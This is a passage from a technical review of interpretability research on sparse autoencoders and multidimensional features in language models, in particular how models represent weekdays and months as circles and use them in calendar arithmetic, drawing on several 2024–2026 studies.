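Some researchers respond to these results by trying to improve the SAE. The artificial data give this approach some support, since TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common directions where the alternatives failed. Another variant, the Matryoshka SAE, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations on its own. In principle, this discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", that latent has to fire on "short" to help reconstruct it. Matryoshka SAEs were among those that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, but those directions occurred independently, so the test lacked the kind of hierarchy where nesting should help.

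Another response is that splitting reflects real structure. A network may represent both mathematics and its branches, such as algebra and geometry, and dictionaries of different sizes would then describe different levels of the same hierarchy. This is plausible for base64 and for the two forms of the letter L, but it doesn't explain absorption, because "starts with S, except in 'short'" is not a level in any sensible hierarchy. Splitting also leaves researchers with many closely related latents. Ronge and colleagues found latents with similar themes difficult to tell apart when they repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1.

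Splitting may also follow from the network's geometry. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent images and text in a shared space. They trained separate SAEs on images and text, then matched latents that were active on the same image-caption pairs. The image and text latents for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. An SAE trained on both kinds of input can reconstruct them more accurately with two baseball latents than when it is forced to use one. Some of the difference in direction may come from the separate training runs, given how much SAEs vary even on identical data. But if the rest is real, the extra latent describes the network correctly, and it is wrong to expect one direction for each human concept.

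Paulo and Belrose instead give up the idea of one correct set of features. They regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and feature discovery as a search for useful categories that researchers can divide further as needed. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. Claim 1 then no longer describes a unique set of units, but it can still serve as advice, which Olah and colleagues also intended it to be. The advice is sound only if following it helps with particular tasks, and it mostly has not helped on those where researchers compared latents with linear probes.

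Some uses of features require a complete list. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could one day enumerate every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Individually useful latents aren't enough for that. If one training run can miss an interpretable feature that another finds, failing to find a latent for lying is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying.

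## Features that need more than one dimension

Paulo and Belrose suggested that two training runs may learn different dictionaries because some features are not single directions. A circle is the simplest example. If a model represented the days of the week as points on a circle, an SAE would need several latents to cover them, and a set of latents rotated a few degrees around the circle might work just as well. The formula in *Toy Models* gives each feature one direction, so either the circle is really several features or the linear representation hypothesis needs revising.

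### Two claims in one hypothesis

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. They disputed the first, that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the second, that an activation vector is a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

An early draft of their work had started a discussion about what the hypothesis meant. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Olah agreed that *Toy Models* had conflated two ideas, though he distinguished them slightly differently. He called a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. He considered this property much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. He thought most interpretability work could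 adapt to features with several dimensions, but if features did not add and scale this way, researchers would have to reopen basic questions such as how to think about weights.

A circular feature can contradict the claim that each feature is a single direction without contradicting the claim that activations are sums of features. In an invented layer with three coordinates, the first two place the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further round. The third coordinate is 1 for text in the past tense and 0 otherwise. Tuesday contributes (0.62, 0.78, 0), so a past-tense sentence about Tuesday gives (0.62, 0.78, 1). This is a sum of two contributions, and removing either leaves the other intact. But no single direction tracks the order of the days. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, along the first coordinate, and along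 any direction in the plane of the circle, the value rises during one part of the week and falls during another.

One could keep the first claim by counting the two weekday coordinates as two features, but any plane can be divided this way, so this explains nothing. One could also give each day its own direction. In the Anthropic note, Olah pointed out that a fixed meaning such as "Tuesday" still corresponds to a ray from the origin, which is why successful probes and steering vectors remain evidence of linearity even if features have several dimensions. He described a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Since a one-dimensional description is always available, calling a feature two-dimensional requires a criterion for when two coordinates belong together.

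### When a feature cannot be divided

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of *d* numbers to each input in some set, and call the feature active on that set. (The 2020 glossary allowed only one number.) Whether a feature is reducible depends on how the resulting points are distributed. It is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split the coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that are separate features in either of two senses.

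The groups may be statistically independent, which makes the feature separable:

p(*a*, *b*) = p(*a*) p(*b*)

Their example is latitude and longitude. Every place has both, but if knowing one gives no information about the other, they are two features that happen to be active together. For real places, the two are only approximately independent, because the longitudes that contain land vary with latitude.

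Alternatively, the feature may be a mixture:

p(*a*, *b*) = *w* p₁(*a*) δ(*b*) + (1 − *w*) p₂(*a*, *b*)

Here δ(*b*) means that *b* is exactly zero. For a share *w* of the inputs, only *a* varies, so the points lie in a lower-dimensional region. The remaining points lie outside it. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction. The poodle coordinate is zero for every beagle, so the supposed multi-dimensional feature "breed" is a set of one-dimensional features that never occur together.

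A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. For example, a feature whose values are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible. It is not separable, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. It is also not a mixture, because any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have zero probability.

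With this definition, Engels and colleagues restated the superposition hypothesis:

*x* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + *V*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is now an irreducible feature made up of one or more numbers, and each *V* is a matrix, rather than a single direction, with one column for each number. The rest of the hypothesis is unchanged, except that the subspaces spanned by the columns of each matrix must now be nearly perpendicular, meaning that any two vectors of length 1 from different subspaces have at most a small dot product.

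They proved that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the width of the layer. In their construction, though, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension, so it would fall to a quarter if every feature needed two dimensions. Their upper bound is much higher, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two. If the construction is close to the best possible, training strongly favors representing each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

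### Seven points on a heptagon

In the models that Engels and colleagues examined, the seven days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon rather than filling a circle evenly. The paper doesn't test its strict definition of reducibility on this shape. Suppose the days are exact points and equally common. A line through Saturday and Sunday then contains two of the seven points. The distance from this line, *b*, is zero for two-sevenths of the inputs and nonzero for the rest, which is the condition for a mixture with *w* = 2/7. The heptagon is therefore reducible under the strict definition, and so is any feature with a finite number of exact values.

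The classification is also sensitive to noise. Real activations scatter a little around each corner, and with any scatter, no line contains a positive share of the points. The heptagon then counts as irreducible, but so do the dog breeds. Engels and colleagues recognized that real data would rarely satisfy the definitions exactly, and replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two indices.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero for independent quantities. The mixture index is the largest share of the inputs that fits into a narrow band around some line:

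*M* = max P( |*v* · *f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v* · *f* + *c*)²] )

The maximum is over all *v* and *c*, which set the line's angle and position. The square root is the typical distance of the points from the line. With ε set to 0.1, the band extends a tenth of that distance on each side of the line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

For the exact heptagon, the best band still contains only two days, so the mixture index is 0.29. Three equally common breeds of dog at the corners of a triangle score 0.67, and an evenly filled circle scores 0.22, because a band along its edge contains an arc. The heptagon's separability index is 1.95 bits, compared with the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day, so its coordinates are far from independent. The softened indices therefore place the heptagon close to the circle and well away from the triangle, which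 seems right. But they don't set a cutoff for when a polygon stops being a set of separate features, and Engels and colleagues concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

Points between the corners would lower the mixture index towards the circle's 0.22. Seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, could have directions that form a heptagon. If exactly one were active at a time, they would produce the same seven points as a single two-dimensional feature with seven values. No index can distinguish these two cases, but points between the corners would help. In the Anthropic note, Olah suggested checking whether the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favor a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B, an open language model, and found that it does place intermediate times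 between the days. This is evidence for a single feature, but it is not conclusive, because two half-active features would also add up to a point between their directions.

### Searching a dictionary for circles

Each SAE latent has a single direction, but Engels and colleagues still started from SAEs to look for irreducible features without knowing in advance what those features represent. They argued that an SAE with only two latents for a circle would have to activate both for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary should instead learn many latents spread around the circle, each covering a small arc. Neighboring latents would then have similar directions, so grouping latents by cosine similarity should gather the whole circle into one cluster.

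They tried this on artificial data. An SAE with ten latents, trained on points from a single circle, spread the latents around the circle and activated only some of them for each point. They then generated points on two circles in perpendicular planes, trained an SAE with 64 latents on those points, and divided the latents into two clusters. Each cluster reconstructed one of the circles almost exactly.

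In GPT-2 Small, Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only its latents, skipped inputs on which none was active, and plotted the result along its first few principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three contained circles with their points in order: one for the days of the week, one for the months of the year, and one for the years of the twentieth century.

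The circles were usually clearest in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which appeared as the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. One would expect a cone from Olah's requirement that features scale, since each day is then a ray along which the activation can be longer or shorter.

The researchers also scored all 1,000 clusters automatically, by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. With another way of combining the indices, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula. The researchers had already found the circles by eye, so the ranking shows that the indices agree with human judgment, but not that they could replace it. The highest-ranked clusters also include those for the word "such" and the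 letter "B", which have no comparably clear interpretation.

Mistral 7B gave a similar result. A simpler clustering method produced about 2,700 clusters from the 65,536 latents of a layer 8 SAE, and the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them. They found the days and the months again, but no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features. The weekday cluster appeared only for a middle range of the similarity threshold. Below that range, all the latents merged into one cluster, and above it, each latent formed its own cluster. Unlike the GPT-2 circles, the Mistral circles had references to the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

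Five circles from about 2,500 inspected clusters is little evidence for a proposal about the general form of features. Engels and colleagues found the low count puzzling and offered several explanations. They might have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak, or there might be few such features to find.

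Later work partly supports the suspicion about clustering. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three latents each for colors, weekdays and temperatures from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and compared several ways of sorting them back into their groups. Cosine similarity failed, while measures based on which latents fire together worked much better. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents covering neighboring parts of a shape need not point in similar directions, and that latents that jointly span its plane may even be perpendicular. The test used only nine latents, and cosine similarity had already found the weekdays in two other models, so it presumably misses only some shapes. The small number of circles found is therefore weak evidence that multi-dimensional features are rare.

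### Circles from compression

One-dimensional features can form a circle in a plot, so the circle alone is not enough to tell what produced it. For *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each passage. Each word was a one-dimensional feature by construction, with a value of 1 if it occurred in the passage and 0 if it did not. They then trained the compressing network from *Toy Models* on these records. With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components.

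Months are correlated, unlike the features in the basic toy model. A passage that mentions January is more likely to mention December or February than August. Overlap between words that occur together can help instead of causing errors, because "December" correctly raises the network's estimate for "Christmas". When a passage lists all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network does not wrongly detect it.

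Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data with twelve features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used the antipodal pairs of *Toy Models*, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. The months in the Wikipedia network also moved towards perpendicular directions as the researchers widened the compressed layer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushed the networks towards arrangements that exploit correlations, because these can work with smaller weights.

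The unit in this network is clearly the word. The circle describes how the words' directions lie relative to one another, and it would be wrong to treat it as a single two-dimensional feature. The network also stores information about the months outside the plane of the circle. A linear decoder recovered which months were present almost perfectly, explaining 98 percent of the variance. It could hardly have done so from two numbers, since the twelve words may occur in any combination.

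Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 = 3) also arrange numbers in circles, but for a different reason. In Prieto and colleagues' version, each pair of numbers occurred only once in the data, so there were no correlations to learn from. The network forms a circle because it needs the sine and cosine of an angle to calculate the answer. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations gives the value of a continuous quantity. For a presence-coding feature, such as a word in the Wikipedia network, a weighted sum only shows whether the feature is present.

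To check that the network computes with these values, they replaced everything outside the value-coding directions with its average. Accuracy stayed at 94 percent. When they removed only the value-coding directions, it fell to 3 percent. Results were similar for a network trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another, with 93 percent accuracy in the first test and 22 percent in the second. Its value-coding features were the cities' map coordinates.

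These experiments are much stronger evidence that the network computes with the plane, but researchers can still count the features in it differently. Prieto and colleagues treat sine and cosine as two value-coding features, each with its own direction. The two form one irreducible feature under the definitions of Engels and colleagues, because the squares of the sine and cosine always add up to 1, so they can't vary independently.

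Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data. A match suggests compressed presence-coding features, and a circle without correlations suggests value-coding. This test is hard to apply to the months in a language model, because they are correlated in text and the model may also have to calculate with them. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two causes in realistic models to future work.

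### Circles from the calendar

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically, starting from word embeddings. Embedding methods learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate a number that is positive if the words occur together more often than expected by chance and negative if they do so less often. For the twelve months, these numbers form a 12 × 12 table.

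In Wikipedia, the number for a pair of months depends mainly on the gap between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table, which determine the principal components of the word vectors, are sine and cosine waves. If *u* is a month's position in the year as a fraction from 0 to 1, its coordinates are proportional to

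(*a*₁ cos 2π*u*, *a*₁ sin 2π*u*, *a*₂ cos 4π*u*, *a*₂ sin 4π*u*, *a*₃ cos 6π*u*, …)

The first two coordinates go round once a year and trace the familiar circle. The next two go round twice a year, the next two three times, and so on. Karkada and colleagues also found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months, which makes the amplitudes shrink as the waves get faster:

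*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

Here σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. Since the slowest wave has the largest amplitude, a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle.

The circle is therefore only part of the representation. Twelve evenly spaced months need 11 coordinates once the average is removed, and the circle uses two. If co-occurrence falls off exactly exponentially, the circle accounts for at most about 63 percent of the variance among the months, whatever σ is. Olah had warned in the Anthropic note against assuming that the remaining components are noise when the first few show a clean shape. Those components may help the model tell neighboring points apart.

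The predictions fit both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Because "may" is also a verb, its embedding is out of place among the months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. Gemma can use context to tell the two meanings apart, and when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular in later layers.

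This derivation makes the presence of a circle poor evidence that a model calculates with it, since an embedding method that does no calendar arithmetic also produces one. Another of their experiments, however, suggests that the circle doesn't depend only on how the twelve months co-occur with one another. They set each co-occurrence between months to the level expected by chance, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words still placed the months in a circle, in the right order.

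The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The circle also survived in a smaller test with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes each word more likely in some seasons than in others. Because it affects so many words, erasing the links between the twelve months barely changes the overall pattern.

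On this account, it is natural to treat the time of year as one continuous feature and the months as samples from it, which would explain why Mistral 7B places "winter" between December and January. But the feature would be the whole family of waves, not just the circle. The explanation also covers only the text a model learns from, and doesn't address how the model uses what it learns.

The definition of irreducibility has the same limitation, because it depends only on how the points are distributed. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on computation, in which a subspace is reducible if it can be split into parts without changing the model's answers on a task. They decided against it because someone has to choose the task first, which rules out an automatic search. The computational definition is probably better for deciding whether a circle is a unit of the network, because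 it requires the model to use the circle. Their interventions suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use circles when they calculate with days and months.

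## What models do with the circles of weekdays and months

GPT-2's activations arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, but the model can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it got eight right, about as many as it would by guessing among the seven days. So a model can have such a geometric arrangement without being able to calculate with it.

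Researchers have intervened on the circles to study whether models that can do calendar arithmetic use the circles to do it, and whether the points between the days represent anything, such as late Monday evening.

### Moving a day around the circle

The weekday prompts followed the template "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every combination of starting day and duration from one to seven days. Another 144 similar prompts covered months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both models got almost no problems right when they were written as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

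Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the day or month. They reduced its activation vectors to their first five principal components and fitted a circular probe, a pair of weighted sums trained to return the day's position on a circle:

(cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7)

Here *α* is the number of the day, and for months the 7 becomes 12. To change Monday to Thursday, they calculated Thursday's position from the formula, rather than taking it from a real prompt about Thursday, and put it into the circular part of the vector. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, because other traces of Monday might otherwise have counteracted the change. If the circle represents the day, the model should now answer "Saturday" to "Two days from Monday is".

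They measured the effect by comparing the model's raw scores for the old and new answers. In the early layers of both models, this edit had nearly as much effect as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying in the first five principal components, and it worked best for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token of the prompt.

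Edits also worked in the plane that Engels and colleagues had found by clustering SAE latents. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, these edits put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32 points, but the other probe had no effect. They suggest that the SAE may have found a more robust feature than the probe did. The latents together located a plane that the model uses, though each latent may be an arbitrary piece of the circle.

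These experiments show that later layers use the plane to identify the day mentioned in the prompt, but not that the circular shape matters. A model that calculated with the circle could add two days to any starting day by rotating the point about 103 degrees. Later layers could instead look up the answer in a table, which would work with any seven distinguishable points.

In another experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to points across a disc with twice the circle's radius. The answer depended on the angle, and they took this as a sign that the model encodes the day as an angle. However, a lookup that returned the day with the nearest direction would also give answers that depend on the angle, because it would divide the disc into seven wedges.

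### Six plus August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses ordinary addition. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not simply rotate around the circle. On a circle, adding four months to November takes the same turn as adding four months to January, so the two should be equally easy. Yet the model answered every month prompt correctly when the answer fell before the end of the year, and only 55 percent when the count went past December. The second group includes many larger numbers, because the prompts went up to 24 months. But even for prompts of 12 months or fewer, most of the errors occurred when the count went past December.

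To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small subspace holding one particular piece of information. For example, they would take the prompt "two months after April" and copy part of the activation vector from "six months after October" into it. If that part holds the starting month and nothing else, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October. The edit is

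*h* = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*꜀ − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

where *h*ₒ is the original vector, *h*꜀ is the vector from the other prompt, and the columns of *R* are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Training adjusts *R* until the edits produce the expected answers, without changing the model itself. Feucht and colleagues then tested the subspace on pairs of prompts that they had not used in training.

At the final token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping only the starting month gave the expected answer 93 percent of the time, and swapping only the number of months did so 98 percent of the time. Each swap changed just an eight-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional vector. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, and a different eight-dimensional subspace held the answer. The same change happened at layer 18 for weekdays, hours of the day, and ordinary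 sums such as "6 + 8 =".

The shared layer suggested a shared mechanism, and copying activations between the tasks confirmed it. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part of the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers comparable month questions without intervention. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never a month. The method learned each subspace from one task alone, so it was not trained to make these transfers work.

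The transfers also show that the model has not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months, but they produced different numbers when Feucht and colleagues copied them into an addition prompt. When the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but for prompts like this one, 63 percent of the transfers produced the correct sum, which here is 30.

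### Clocks with ten hours

The model does use circles to add, but they are circles for numbers. A number *n* can be represented by its position on a clock with *T* hours:

(cos 2π*n*/*T*, sin 2π*n*/*T*)

Earlier studies had found that language models represent numbers on several such clocks at once, with periods that suit base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10. On a clock with ten hours, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, where both 4 and 14 fall. These three periods determine only the last digit. Longer periods, such as 20, distinguish 14 from 4, which the model must do to answer "February" rather than "April".

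Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these clocks on ordinary sums and used them to steer the calendar tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the clocks to 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". On average, this moved the answers to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to make the new values ten times as large as the natural ones, and results varied widely between prompts. Steering worked for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". They conclude that these features may not fully override what later layers compute. The transfers between tasks used values from real runs, so they are better evidence for addition than the steering.

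The layer 18 MLP's effect on addition comes mostly from a small group of neurons. Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, whose output lies largely in the subspace for the answer to a sum. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent. Almost all the neurons most involved in the calendar tasks are among the 28.

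Each of the 28 neurons fires with a single period as the sum increases and writes to the plane of the clock with the same period. Neurons in this model multiply two weighted sums, after passing one through an activation function. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 use one weighted sum mainly to read the starting point and the other to read the number to add. In one neuron with a period of 5, for example, the first responds to hours that are multiples of five and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of one when divided by five. Multiplication helps because the cosine of a sum of two angles can be built from products of their sines and cosines. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up, and the total points to the right position on that clock.

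Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues deleted just these two, the model gave more probability to answers next to the right one. This may explain why the model uses short periods. A clock with 100 hours could represent every number the model needs here, but neighboring numbers would be only 3.6 degrees apart.

These neurons also complicate the idea of polysemanticity. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, has one role in an addition that doesn't depend on what the model is counting. It responds in much the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", so someone who saw only a list of texts that activate it might wrongly conclude that it mixes months with times of day.

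The results for weekdays are less consistent. The transfers between tasks made the most sense if Monday counted as 5, but the steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Deleting the 28 neurons showed that the model needs them for weekdays too, but Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how it numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

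### Where the circle is

The two sets of results mostly concern different places in the model, though they look contradictory. Engels and colleagues changed the model's activations at the token that names the day or month, in early layers. Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the final token, in layer 18. Using circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues, they also found the circle for the starting day or month at its own token in every part of the model they examined. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum.

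Feucht and colleagues also found that changing the token for the starting day stops affecting the answer after about layer 17, close to where the effect faded for Engels and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the model uses the circle at "August" to identify the month in the question, converts that month to the number 8, adds 6, and converts the total back to a month, which again has a place on a circle. Nobody has traced either conversion in detail.

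The failure to find a circle at layer 18 is weak evidence by itself, because the probes covered only the first five principal components and a fainter circle could lie outside them. The model's distinction between 3 and 15 is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on a probe and a model that tracked only positions in a year would not need to distinguish them.

If this account is right, Engels and colleagues correctly found that these models use the calendar circles, but overstated the circles' role by calling them "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The circles would carry an input to a calculation that the model does in another form. It is unclear how far this account applies beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and their intervention worked best for weekdays, where the evidence for ordinary addition is least clear.

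The case for features with more than one dimension also holds up fairly well under these results. The period of 2 needs only one direction, because odd and even numbers lie at opposite ends of a line. But the clocks with periods of 5 and 10 need both a sine and a cosine, and the neurons in layer 18 combine the two to add. This is closer to calculating with a circle than anything researchers have shown for months.

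### Steering between the days

If Mistral 7B represents time as one continuous quantity, the arc from Monday to Tuesday should stand for the hours in between. Engels and colleagues plotted where the model places phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found evidence that intermediate times fall on this arc. They did not test whether these shifts in position affected the model's output.

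Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the effect of moving a model's activations from one day to another. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the final token's activations in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then steered the activations from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along this curve or in a straight line.

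Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved steadily through the days in order. It jumped between days that aren't neighbors along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the circle. Sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any single day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues described each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They averaged these lists for each correct answer and drew a second curve through the averages. The distance between the model's outputs and this second curve, summed over the 50 steps, was 0.34 when they steered along the activation curve and 0.93 when they steered in a straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

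The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the activation curve, the paths it found for weekdays scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. Similar experiments with letters, ages and a small video model also favored curves.

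Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behavior, and they propose positions along such curves as the right units for causal analysis. Their evidence against straight lines is strong, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation vector, while steering along the curve changed only its first 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original activation. This difference may explain some of the unnatural outputs.

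There is weaker evidence that the points between the days mean something. For weekdays, only seven points on each curve come from the model's own activations or outputs, and a formula fills in the rest. An output halfway between Monday and Tuesday lies close to the output curve because it divides its probability between the two days. This doesn't show that the model ever produces the halfway activation, or that this activation represents a time between Monday and Tuesday.

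### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the arcs are mostly empty. They fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2, so that most of the model's layers came after the intervention. Their main prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which don't require the model to answer with a day.

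Equal steps around this ring changed the output very little near each day and much more between days. Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation, in any direction, would alter the activations in layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The minima continued inward and outward from the ring, forming the spokes of the title. Earlier studies had found that models respond little to small changes around the activations they naturally produce, so the minima suggest that the model naturally produces the activations at the days but not those on the arcs between them.

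The size of the effect depends greatly on the direction of the change. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them for changes along the ring, but only 1.12 times as sensitive when averaged over all directions. The corresponding ratios for Mistral 7B were 6.7 and 1.3. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appeared only along the ring, with a ratio of 1.3. Part of the effect comes from the model's scores for the names of the days. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these tokens from the output, the pattern weakened, but the seven peaks remained.

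They also repeated the experiment on the arithmetic prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday token in layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer token in layer 28 produced smooth changes. They attribute the smoothness to the late layer, where an activation turns almost directly into scores for the next token. This is plausible because the steps in their main experiment grew sharper from layer to layer. But the two interventions also act on different circles, since the weekday token holds the day in the question and the answer token holds the result.

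Steps in the output show how later layers respond to the ring, but the ring may still encode finer distinctions that those layers round off. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for anything that the arcs between its points might represent, starting with the time of day.

They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with different clock times. The plane of the weekdays contained only 0.2 percent of the variation between hours. Within the plane, early times shifted the activation toward the previous day and late times toward the next, as Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the arcs between days represented the hours evenly, a time just after midnight should be more than 20 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same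 size.

The model does not seem to use these small shifts to predict the time of day. Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday token up to halfway to a neighboring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the direction that separates "late" from "early", removed its component along the ring, and made changes of the same size along what remained. These moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the representation of the time of day that Llama uses lies almost entirely outside the ring.

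The arcs might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favored one day. When the days were two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one along each day's spoke. As the sentence became less certain, the clusters moved toward the center of the ring without turning toward each other. When the sentence favored both days equally, the average distance from the center was 21 to 27 percent smaller than when it named one day with certainty. For neighboring days, the clusters were too close together to separate cleanly. Averaging the activations for each sentence type would have hidden the two clusters, because their average lies between them even if no activation does.

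Finally, Gupta and colleagues searched ordinary web text for contexts they hadn't thought of that might put activations in the arcs between days. They selected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens that ended with the name of a day, and used a third of them to find the weekday plane. In the remaining excerpts, activations for the same day were widely scattered, and many lay between the days. But when they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days, they found that the context usually shifted all seven points together. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days removed most of the scatter and left seven distinct clusters. A context that meant "late in the day" could have rotated the seven points around the ring. The subtraction would not have hidden such a rotation, but they found almost none.

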